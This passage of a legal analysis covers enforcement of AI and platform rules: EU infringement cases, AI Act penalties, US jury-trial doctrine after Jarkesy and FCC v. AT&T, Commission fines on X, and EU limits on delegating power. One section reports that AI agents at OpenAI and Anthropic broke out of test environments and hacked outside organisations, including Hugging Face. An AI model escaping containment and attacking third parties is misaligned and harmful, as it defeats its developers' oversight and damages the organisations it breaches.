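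The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking the Court to declare that Spain was in breach of Articles 51 and 52 of the DSA on 16 February 2025. Article 51 lists the powers a coordinator must have and requires states to lay down procedures for using them. Article 52 requires states to set penalties and notify the Commission of them. That date was Spain's deadline to comply, two months after the reasoned opinion, and the Court judges a state by its position at the deadline. A Spanish law passed later would therefore not defeat the Commission's claim, though the Commission could withdraw it.

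The Commission has asked only for the declaration and its legal costs, not a fine. The treaties let it seek a financial penalty in a first case only when a state has failed to notify measures implementing a directive, a type of EU law that states must write into national law. The DSA and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly. To have a state fined over a missing AI authority, the Commission would have to win one case and then, if the state did not comply with the judgment, bring a second.

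Poland's delay is the most openly political. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let authorities order platforms to remove illegal content, arguing that it risked "administrative censorship" (Seavon, 2026, *Poland's DSA veto shows how national politics can stall EU tech rules*). The veto explains why Poland had still not complied in 2026, but not why it missed the original deadline two years earlier. The digital ministry then prepared two separate bills. According to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt EU digital laws says Polish minister*, they would make the telecoms regulator the coordinator and give some supervision to the competition and broadcasting authorities. The government sent a new implementing bill to the lower house on 9 June (Sejm, 2026, *Druk nr 2694*). Two days later, the house passed a separate bill to create Poland's AI authority, and that bill also needed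 the President's signature.

Czechia's digital economy bill covers authorities' supervisory powers, their procedures for applying EU regulations and companies' liability, but also commercial messages and data altruism, according to the epravo.cz article *Návrh nového zákona o digitální ekonomice*. Combining these subjects saves parliamentary time if the bill passes quickly, but otherwise the regulator has to wait for agreement on matters that have little to do with it. The October 2025 general election probably also slowed the bill, and two early elections in 2024 and 2025 may have slowed Portugal's legislation.

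### No announced case under the AI Act

The Commission warned member states before the AI Act deadline that it might open infringement procedures against those that missed it. Sixteen months later, it does not appear to have opened one over AI authorities, though it publicises only its main infringement decisions and could have sent an early letter without announcing it. A Commission report on its digital work describes "engaging with Member States" on the AI Act and gives cybersecurity, not AI, as its example of infringement cases.

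A state that designates its authorities late may still face infringement proceedings. On 19 November 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the designation of authorities for the EU's deforestation law, which was due by the end of 2023, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria received a notice even though it had designated authorities for every commodity except rubber.

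The Commission may be holding back because it would have to pursue so many states at once. The EU legislature has also responded to the delays with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, giving national authorities less to enforce for now. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, acknowledges that delays in setting up national governance and missing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But the Act's prohibitions, including the ban on emotion-reading at work, already apply, and the Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

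If the Commission does sue, it could model the suit on its case against Spain, citing Articles 70 and 99 of the AI Act instead of Articles 51 and 52 of the DSA.

### What a company could argue

A judgment against a state does not cancel its regulator's actions against a company. The company has to contest a demand or fine in a national court, though the Commission's case against the state could help it. For instance, if Spain's platform coordinator fined a company, the company could point out that Spain did not dispute that it had failed to adopt the necessary measures.

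A company's argument depends on how far the member state has got in setting up the authority. If the state has only announced the body, the company can argue that it is not an authority. If a law names the body but gives it no powers, the company can refuse an inspection or a demand for documents. The company can also argue that the wrong authority acted. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* counts 17 market surveillance authorities in France's planned structure, often with overlapping mandates, so disputes over which one is responsible for a particular system seem likely.

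The authority's best reply is that the AI Act is a regulation and applies without any national law repeating it, so the company had to obey it whether or not anyone was ready to enforce it. Under settled EU case law, national authorities must also apply EU rules that are clear and unconditional. The strength of this reply depends on what the authority is trying to do.

The Act sometimes determines which body is the authority. Article 74 makes existing product regulators responsible by default for AI in products such as medical devices, and financial supervisors responsible for certain AI used by banks. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* argues on this basis that many of these authorities already exist. The Commission supported that reading in its June 2025 letter by asking states to justify any departure from these defaults. A medical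 device regulator could therefore defend itself reasonably well without a new national law, but a telecoms regulator with a general AI remit could not, because the Act does not make it responsible by default.

It is harder to predict how a court would rule on an authority's powers. The AI Act's provisions on access to documents and data, and on ordering corrections, are precise enough for a court to apply directly. But the general EU regulation on product checks requires member states to give their authorities inspection powers, which suggests that the authorities do not have them until a state acts. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the Court of Justice held that a company could not rely on parts of a farming regulation because they left important choices to member states and Italy had not yet made them. A company could use the same reasoning to challenge an authority whose state has not yet given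 it inspection powers.

The Commission's case against Spain also supports the company's position. The DSA lists the coordinator's powers in detail, yet the Commission still argues that Spain had to grant them. If the list alone conferred those powers, Spain's failure would have mattered much less. The authority could answer that a state can breach its duty to legislate even where the EU rule applies directly, as the Court has held in other fields. On that basis, a national court might well accept a simple request for documents but reject a search of the company's offices.

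### Why penalties are the weakest point

The authority's reliance on direct effect is most likely to fail when it imposes fines. Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties, including whether an authority or a court imposes them. The authority could argue that the call centre knew it risked a fine, because prohibited practices "shall be subject to" fines under the article. But the article does not establish who can fine the call centre or by what procedure. The legislature could have granted that power directly, as it did in a separate article that lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models.

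The Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in 2004. Rolex and other brand owners wanted an investigation into counterfeit goods passing through Austria. An EU regulation prohibited such transit but left penalties to the member states, and the Austrian court thought national criminal law might not cover it. The Court of Justice had long held that a directive cannot by itself create or increase criminal liability. It applied the same principle to this regulation because it too depended on national law for penalties. If Austrian law did not punish the transit, the regulation alone could not justify criminal penalties.

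That case concerned criminal law, and most AI Act fines will be administrative. This difference may not help the authority much, because European courts consider a penalty's purpose and severity as well as its label, and a fine of several per cent of turnover is plainly meant to punish. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires such a punishment to have a legal basis at the time of the conduct. No court has yet applied this reasoning to Article 99, but a company fined before its state adopted penalty rules would have a strong case.

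Once parliament passed the missing rules, the authority could fine the call centre for continuing to use the software after those rules took effect. It would struggle to punish use in the earlier months, even though the ban already applied. The data protection authority might also fine the call centre under the GDPR for how it handled its employees' personal data, without relying on the AI Act.

The software's supplier would gain less from one state's delay than a platform would under the DSA. The DSA makes the coordinator in a platform's home country solely responsible for enforcing most of the platform's duties, so if that coordinator lacks powers, the platform can go largely unsupervised across the EU. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise the systems on their own markets. If the supplier also sold the software in Denmark, the Danish authorities could investigate it there even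 if the supplier's home state had not yet legislated.

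## Fines: who may find a violation and impose a penalty

A company can object that the same authority investigated, accused and punished it, even if the authority's penalty rules are complete. Officials who have spent two years building a case are unlikely to conclude that it was weak. Companies raise this objection in both the United States and Europe, but the courts answer it differently. In the United States, the Constitution sometimes requires a jury trial before the federal government can collect a penalty. European courts let a regulator impose the fine itself, as long as a court can fully re-examine it afterwards.

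Neither US nor EU law automatically forbids one body from both investigating a case and deciding it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state medical board could investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The doctor needed evidence of bias beyond the board members' earlier investigation. American companies have had more success with the narrower argument that a jury should have decided the facts.

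### When *Jarkesy* requires a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20. In 2010 Congress expanded the power of the SEC, the securities regulator, to seek penalties in its own hearings instead of in court. In one such hearing, the SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and it ordered him and his firm to pay a $300,000 civil penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury.

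The Court first asked whether the case was "legal in nature". Historically, English courts of law used juries and could award money, while courts of equity sat without juries and mostly ordered people to do something or stop doing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court gave the most weight to the remedy. A civil penalty punishes the wrongdoer instead of restoring what the victim lost, so it is a legal remedy. The claim also closely resembled common-law fraud, which confirmed that the case was legal in nature.

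The Court then considered an exception for cases involving "public rights", which Congress can let an agency decide without a jury. The Court has never fully defined the exception, but recognised examples include tax collection, immigration, foreign commerce, public benefits and patents. The majority warned that the exception has no basis in the Constitution's text and refused to extend it to a claim so much like fraud.

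How *Jarkesy* applies to AI enforcement depends on the violation. A penalty for lying to customers about having tested a model for dangerous capabilities would closely resemble the one in *Jarkesy*. But a duty to report an incident within 72 hours has no obvious counterpart in the common law. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed in-house penalties for breaches of workplace safety rules, partly because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it, so a federal AI office could rely on the older case to defend fines for late reports. However, the majority's emphasis on the remedy makes *Atlas Roofing* a risky basis for a new penalty system.

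Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let dozens of agencies impose civil penalties. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far it reaches. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* criticises several of them for applying it too broadly, including in a case about an FTC order telling a tax software company to stop deceptively advertising "free" services. The article's author works for Democracy Forward, which filed a brief on the government's side in the later telephone case, but the criticism has some force, because an order to stop advertising resembles the remedies that courts of equity gave without a jury and is not a penalty. If higher courts extended *Jarkesy* to such orders, the FTC would have to take more of its cases about deceptive AI claims to court.

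The Supreme Court also agreed in 2026 to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which concerns in-house penalties against an employer of temporary foreign farm workers. The employer says it was entitled to have a court decide the case, and the government can invoke the public rights exception for immigration. A broad reading of that exception would help AI regulators most where their work involves a recognised category. For example, penalties for breaking export controls on models have a plausible connection to foreign commerce, while penalties for misleading American customers do not.

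### The telephone carriers' fines

The Supreme Court found a limit to *Jarkesy* in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided 8–1 on 4 June 2026. Mobile phone carriers had sold access to their customers' locations through intermediaries, and news reports in 2018 revealed abuses. After an investigation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the carriers had failed to protect the data. In 2024 it assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T, $47 million against Verizon, $80 million against T-Mobile and $12 million against Sprint.

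A carrier that receives such an order, which the statute calls a forfeiture, can pay and go to a federal appeals court, which decides legal questions for itself but largely defers to the FCC on the facts and has no jury. The carrier can also choose not to pay. The FCC must then refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. If the department sues, the carrier gets a de novo trial, in which the court decides the facts and the law afresh and a jury is available.

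AT&T and Verizon paid their fines and appealed, arguing that the FCC had done what *Jarkesy* forbids. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T. It thought a jury trial would come too late after the FCC had already found the facts and declared the carrier guilty. The Second Circuit ruled against Verizon.

Chief Justice Roberts, who had also written *Jarkesy*, sided with the FCC. The Seventh Amendment, he reasoned, does not fix the stage at which a jury must hear the case, provided that this happens before anyone conclusively decides what the company owes. He found that the forfeiture orders decided nothing conclusively because:

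- the FCC cannot collect the money itself, whereas the SEC could have Jarkesy's wages garnished or the amount taken from his tax refunds;
- a carrier that does not pay owes no interest and no further penalty;
- the FCC cannot hold an unpaid order against the carrier in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment;
- the FCC's findings carry no weight at the trial, where, in words from the opinion quoted in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), it is "as if the Commission never found any facts at all".

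The carriers replied that the choice was unfair in practice. A company that depends on the FCC for licences does not want to defy it, and an unanswered order can damage the company's reputation for years while the government decides whether to sue. Roberts answered that the Constitution allows a harder choice, the one criminal defendants face when they decide whether to plead guilty. Precedent supports his answer, but he overlooked that a criminal defendant knows a trial is coming, while a carrier that waits may never get one.

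AT&T and Verizon had together paid more than $100 million under FCC orders that, according to the Court, had never obliged them to pay. The Court did not decide whether they should get the money back. Justice Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have returned the payments. The orders had said that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and he thought the carriers had believed this in good faith.

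### A $1 million penalty under two statutes

Suppose Congress creates a federal AI office. The office concludes that Meridale, the fictional developer, falsely told customers it had tested a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The office assesses a $1 million penalty.

One possible statute lets the office collect the money. A hearing officer on its staff takes testimony, its director confirms the decision, and the Treasury deducts $1 million from Meridale's next tax refund. Meridale can appeal, but the appeals court will accept the office's findings if substantial evidence supports them. This is very close to the SEC's procedure in *Jarkesy*, and Meridale would probably win because the penalty is a punishment, the charge resembles fraud, and the case involves none of the recognised public rights. That would be so even if the hearing officer was scrupulously fair and Congress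 had made that officer properly removable.

Under an alternative statute modelled on the FCC's, the office holds the same hearing and orders the same $1 million penalty, but Meridale can ignore the order. The office then has to send its file to the Justice Department. If the department sues, its lawyers must call the witnesses again and persuade a jury that Meridale made a false claim. If the jury finds that Meridale did run the tests, the company owes nothing. If the jury finds against Meridale, the judge, who is not bound by the office's figure, can set the amount, because the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that the right to a jury covers liability but not the size of a civil penalty.

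This statute would very probably survive a Seventh Amendment challenge, as long as Congress did not add pressure to pay. The Court might treat the order as binding if interest ran from the date it was issued, or if developers with unpaid penalties could not release new models. Avoiding that second rule would be awkward for an office that also issued licences, since it would naturally want to consider a developer's record.

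### What a jury trial costs the regulator

The alternative statute makes the AI office depend on the Justice Department to finish its cases. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the department would weigh its resources, competing priorities and view of the evidence, and might not sue even if the office had found a clear violation. A case about AI testing would also need lawyers who can explain the tests to a jury, so the department might reasonably prefer an easier case. A trial over a $50,000 penalty could cost the government more than it recovered.

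Presidential control adds to the problem. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the leaders of most regulators as well as the attorney general, so political control no longer sets the Justice Department apart. But a developer with friends in the White House would have two chances to have a case dropped, one at the office and one at the department. A decision not to sue would also attract less attention than cancelling a penalty the office had already collected.

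Companies may become more willing to wait now that the Court has made clear they do not have to pay. That would lead to more trials or more penalties that the government never pursues. Some commentators expect the Justice Department's extra work to be small. That is plausible, because litigation is expensive and a developer that sells to banks or hospitals may prefer a quiet payment to a public trial about whether its product is safe. At least 11 other federal statutes already use similar procedures, according to a brief filed in the case. The federal energy regulator, for example, can assess a penalty over hydropower after an informal hearing but must go to court if the company refuses to pay.

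Congress could make the AI office less dependent on the Justice Department by letting it bring its own lawsuits. The FTC must normally offer a civil penalty case to the department first, but it can sue in its own name if the department does not act within 45 days. An AI office with similar power would still need to win at trial and employ enough trial lawyers to do so.

Another option, which some members of Congress proposed after *Jarkesy*, is to let a company facing an in-house hearing move the case to federal court. A company that stayed with the agency, perhaps because the hearing was cheaper and less public, would be giving up its jury voluntarily. *FCC v. AT&T* partly supports this idea. The Court did not object to letting carriers choose review without a jury, but the FCC's orders were not binding, whereas the agency's decision under this proposal would bind a company that chose the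 in-house hearing.

### Why state AI offices face less risk

Meridale could not use *Jarkesy* against New York's or Illinois' AI office. The Bill of Rights originally limited only the federal government. Through the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, the Supreme Court gradually applied most of those rights to the states, including free speech and the right to a jury in serious criminal cases, but never the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases. In *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railroad v. Bombolis* (1916), the Court held that the Seventh Amendment does not govern state courts, and it has not overruled that decision. State constitutions have their own jury rights, which vary in scope.

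The state AI laws also leave the largest penalties to the courts. The attorney general accuses the developer and a court decides, so the objection to one body acting as both prosecutor and judge does not apply. If Congress designed a federal office this way, the office would avoid most of the *Jarkesy* problem, provided that the defendant could have a jury.

As an exception, DIGIT and its Illinois counterpart can charge developers $1,000 a day for filing failures. A developer that filed its disclosure statement 90 days late could owe $90,000 without a court finding that it was late. The Fourteenth Amendment still guarantees the developer due process, but under *Withrow* it would need evidence of bias. The facts will also rarely be in doubt, since the question is whether the developer filed by the deadline.

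The developer would have a better argument if the officials who decided the penalty profited from it. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who was paid for hearing a case only if he convicted the defendant. A state AI office should therefore keep the money from fines separate from the pay of the people who hear its cases.

### The Commission's power to fine model developers

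The European Commission can investigate the developer of a general-purpose AI model, decide that it broke the law and impose a binding fine, all without going to court. This is the combination of powers that an American company would most like to challenge. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks one of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholds information or supplies false information, ignores a demand for corrective measures, or refuses to let the Commission examine its model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

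The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer in writing, whereas companies in EU cartel cases get at least four weeks and can also ask for an oral hearing. Three weeks is not long to reply to technical findings about a frontier model, although the Commission can allow more.

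The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not share what they read with the developer's own staff. This rule protects rivals' secrets, but an engineer who built the model might notice a mistake that an outside expert would miss.

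The Commission can use some of its powers without a fining procedure. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the rules. It can also keep a model off the market, which could cost a developer about to release its main product far more than the eventual fine.

### Full judicial review as the European answer

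The European defence of such powers comes largely from *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU institution. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a pharmaceutical company, €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. The company argued that a tribunal should have imposed the fine, because the Convention guarantees anyone facing a criminal charge a hearing before an independent tribunal.

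The human rights court accepted that the fine was criminal, whatever Italian law called it. But it held that an administrative body can impose such a fine if the company can then challenge it in a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning the power to overturn the decision on questions of both fact and law. The Italian courts had examined the evidence and could change the amount of the fine, so the court found that Italy had respected the Convention. One judge dissented, partly because he doubted that the Italian courts could replace the authority's technical judgments with their own.

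The EU's Court of Justice adopted the same reasoning in *Schindler v Commission* (2013), a case about a lift manufacturers' cartel. The EU is not a party to the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the corresponding rights at least as strongly. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them, though a developer's case would start in the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. A developer that argued only that the Commission should not be both prosecutor and judge would almost certainly lose.

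The more serious question is how closely the judges will review the Commission's decision. They have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine. They can also annul the finding that a company broke the law, but they cannot replace it with their own. EU courts have traditionally given the Commission some latitude on complex economic and technical assessments. In *KME v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice said that this latitude does not excuse judges from an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

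AI cases will make that promise harder to keep. Judges can decide from emails whether a developer shared a price list with its rivals, but deciding whether it adequately assessed the risk that a model would escape from a test environment takes expertise that the AI Office has and courts lack. If judges checked only for obvious mistakes, a developer could argue that nobody independent had really decided whether it broke the law. Judges could avoid this by appointing their own experts, which EU procedure allows but the courts seldom do.

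European review also burdens the company more than an American de novo trial does. The Commission must still prove the violation, but the judges generally consider only the errors that the company alleges. A lawsuit does not suspend the fine, so the company normally has to pay it or provide a bank guarantee while the case is pending.

| Penalty | Who decides first | What a court does | When the company has to pay |
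|---|---|---|---|
| SEC fraud penalty before *Jarkesy* | The SEC | Reviews the law, largely defers on facts | Once the SEC's order is final |
| FCC forfeiture | The FCC | Holds a new trial, with a jury available | After the government wins in court |
| New York penalty for a late AI incident report | A court | Hears the attorney general's case | After judgment |
| Commission fine on a model developer | The Commission | Reviews law and facts, can change the amount | Before the court rules, unless the company provides a guarantee or the court suspends the fine |

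### X's challenge to its €120 million fine

The first comparable Commission fine to be challenged in court came under the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users about which accounts were genuine, that its database of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

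Three separate lawsuits appeared on the General Court's website on 16 February 2026, according to Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*. Elon Musk brought one and X.AI Holdings, another of his companies, brought a second. X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings brought the third together. Supporters and critics of the DSA have described the litigation in very different terms. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the X.AI Holdings case, is a drier guide. It lists eight pleas, which fall into four groups:

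- Who is liable. X.AI Holdings says that the Commission never notified it of a decision designating it as responsible for a very large platform. It also says that it is not the "provider" of X, and that the Commission wrongly treated Musk and his companies as a single economic entity.
- Fair procedure. It says that the Commission did not properly notify it of the objections, relied on evidence it had not disclosed and refused full access to the file.
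- The meaning of the rules. It disputes the Commission's reading of the DSA's provisions on deceptive design, advertising databases and researchers' access to data.
- The fine. It says that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, used the wrong figures, ignored the novelty of the violation and punished the company for a period before it existed.

None of these pleas contests the Commission's power to both investigate and punish the same company. Omitting that challenge was probably sensible after *Menarini*. The procedural complaints are more promising because they concern what the Commission did in one case, and the General Court can annul a decision for a serious breach of the right to be heard. The other applicants may argue their cases differently.

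The argument over the single economic entity could matter most for AI. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one undertaking and calculates the maximum fine from the whole group's turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the turnover of the "provider". If an AI laboratory with a turnover of €1 billion belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million based on the laboratory's turnover and €9 billion based on the group's. The General Court's interpretation of the DSA would not be binding for the AI Act, but if the Commission lost this point against X, it would find it hard to use group turnover against an AI developer.

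The Commission has answered only briefly in public. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the press that it was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" and had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission will have to answer the pleas in detail in its written defence.

On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene in support of the applicants in the cases brought by Musk and by X's companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government objects mainly to the Commission reaching beyond X to Musk himself and to other American companies he controls. An intervener must show an interest in the result, and the department cites the effect on American technology companies and on relations with the EU. Those concerns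 would apply equally to an AI fine, since most of the leading model developers are American.

As of early December 2026, the General Court does not appear to have ruled on the fine or on the American application. Meanwhile, X has had to start complying. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising database and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had thought the plan insufficient as a whole. X could therefore win its case after making many of the changes it says the law did not require.

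### The reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's power to fine AI companies may also soon be tested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that in August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

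On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the Commission's response that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet accused either company, and an investigation could end without a fine.

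The companies' most obvious defence is that the Act does not cover research. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think this puts them outside the Commission's authority. The defence would be weaker if the model was already on sale when it was tested. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

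The companies could also challenge a fine on timing. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies on 31 July, two days before its power to fine began. The Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, so a fine for the hacks alone would be open to challenge. The Commission could reply that the Act had announced the penalty in 2024, giving developers ample warning, but it would be safer to base a fine on failures that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate containment of later tests. It could also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers to its requests, though the company might argue that the research exclusion made the request unlawful.

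These arguments concern what the Act covers and when it applied, so moving the fining power to an independent court would not resolve them. The objection to the Commission's combined roles would matter again if the case depended on whether a developer's safety precautions were good enough. The AI Office would have investigated the escape, judged the precautions and drafted the decision, and the General Court would have to decide how much of that technical judgment to examine for itself.

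## Delegation: how much power agencies and private auditors may hold

When a court reviews a technical judgment about an AI model, it may also have to ask whether the right body made that judgment. Delegation law limits how far one body can hand its power to another. A company can use it to argue that whoever classified its model, or failed it in an audit, had no right to decide. The limits differ according to who gives power to whom:

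- A legislature gives power to a regulator. Congress might tell an AI commission to write testing rules and leave it to choose what they require.
- An EU institution gives power to a separate agency. The Commission's supervision of general-purpose models could move to a new AI agency.
- A public body gives power to a private one. A state might rely on an auditing firm to check a developer's safety precautions.

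### Meroni and its successors

The European rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a fund to even out the price of imported scrap metal. It delegated the work to two Brussels bodies formed under Belgian private law, which calculated what each steel company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay.

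The Court held that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", which it must supervise and which courts must be able to review. It may not delegate discretion so wide that the other body makes economic policy, because the treaty gave that responsibility to the institution. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) notes that the delegation was unlawful even though the High Authority had an observer with a veto on the bodies' boards. In *Romano* (1981), the Court added that such bodies could not adopt acts with the force of law.

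Many of today's EU agencies would struggle to meet that standard, and the Court relaxed it in a 2014 case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The United Kingdom argued that ESMA's emergency power to ban short selling violated the *Meroni* doctrine and exceeded Article 114. But ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months. The Court ruled that an agency may have some discretion if the legislation sets objective criteria and judges can check that the agency followed them. It did not follow *Romano* because the treaties now let companies challenge agencies' binding acts in court, which implies that agencies can adopt such acts.

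### What the Single Resolution Board may decide alone

When a large bank fails, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) can propose "resolution" instead of ordinary insolvency. Resolution means selling or restructuring the bank and making shareholders and some creditors bear losses. In June 2017 the SRB drew up a scheme that sold Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same morning.

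Investors who had lost their money sued the Single Resolution Board (SRB), and the General Court let the case proceed. In *Commission v SRB* (2024) the Court of Justice reversed. The General Court had treated the SRB's technical work as separate from the Commission's policy choices, but the Court of Justice considered the two "inextricably linked". The resolution scheme had no legal force until the Commission endorsed it, so the investors should have sued the Commission.

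This solution keeps legal responsibility with an institution, but it does not guarantee that the institution makes the real decision. The Commission had little time to study the Banco Popular scheme. Simoncini cites another scholar's objection that, because the General Court let the Commission rely on the SRB's reasons, it was impossible to tell whether the Commission had exercised its own judgment.

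In *ABLV Bank v SRB*, decided on 11 December 2025, the Court considered whether the SRB can ever act without the Commission. In February 2018 the US Treasury proposed to designate ABLV, a Latvian bank, as a money laundering concern, and ABLV could no longer make payments in dollars. The European Central Bank concluded on 23 February that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The SRB decided the same day that resolving it was not necessary in the public interest. ABLV argued that the SRB had no power to adopt a formal decision against resolution.

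The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, dismissed the appeal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, its reasoning began with the legislation, which requires the Commission's endorsement for a resolution scheme but not for a decision against one. The Court then explained why this was compatible with Meroni:

- The SRB only had to find that the legal conditions for resolution were not all met. It did not have to choose between ways of resolving the bank, which would have meant balancing financial stability against the interests of states, shareholders and creditors.
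- Objective criteria in the legislation confined its assessment of those conditions.
- The decision ended the procedure without imposing any measures on the bank or committing any money.

The last point is more convincing about public money than about ABLV's position. A bank that fails without resolution faces liquidation, so a refusal can matter to its owners as much as a rescue would. The "public interest" is also an unusually open criterion to call objective. But the judgment helps with Simoncini's question of when an agency can act alone, as ESMA can, and when it needs the Commission to share responsibility. An agency's power to act alone is easier to defend if the legislature has listed the conditions for using it and the decision does not require the agency to trade one public goal against another.

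### Testing a hypothetical EU AI agency

Critics of the present arrangement would like the EU legislature to move AI enforcement from the Commission to a separate agency. No court has considered such a body, so the analysis below is inference from the financial cases.

The agency could probably classify models as posing systemic risk. Checking whether a model's training exceeded the computing threshold involves little discretion. The AI Act also allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold using listed criteria, such as its capabilities and number of users. The ESMA ruling would help the agency here because the legislature chose the criteria, although it did not set their weights. The agency could not change the threshold, because the treaties let the legislature delegate the power to amend parts of a law to the Commission but not to an agency.

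An order to withdraw a model would be harder to defend. A temporary emergency ban under strict conditions would resemble ESMA's ban on short selling. But a permanent withdrawal could disrupt thousands of businesses, and the agency would have to weigh that harm against an uncertain danger, much as in a bank resolution scheme. The safest design would therefore let the agency draft the order and require the Commission to endorse it. The developer would then sue the Commission. If the agency decided after an investigation not to withdraw the model, *ABLV* suggests that it could close the case alone.

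ESMA already fines credit rating agencies under a regulation that lists the violations, sets a range of fines for each, and specifies how much to add or subtract for aggravating and mitigating facts. For fines on model developers, the AI Act sets only a ceiling and some general factors. An agency that inherited these rules would have much more discretion than ESMA. The legislature could reduce the legal risk by copying ESMA's scales.

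Simoncini argues that the Court should stop separating technical decisions from political ones, since complex technical assessments can involve value judgments. AI regulation supports her point, because an agency can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack but has to make a value judgment about how often is too often. Under her approach, the agency could make that judgment as long as the legislature had already set the priorities. The AI Act would need more detail to meet that condition, because it defines systemic risk very broadly.

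The AI Office avoids these difficulties because it is part of the Commission, which holds the enforcement powers itself and does not delegate them to a separate body. The closest thing to a Meroni problem is the Commission's right to appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission can take their advice, but if it adopted their conclusions without examining them, a developer could argue that it had delegated its decision to them.

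### Congress and the "intelligible principle"

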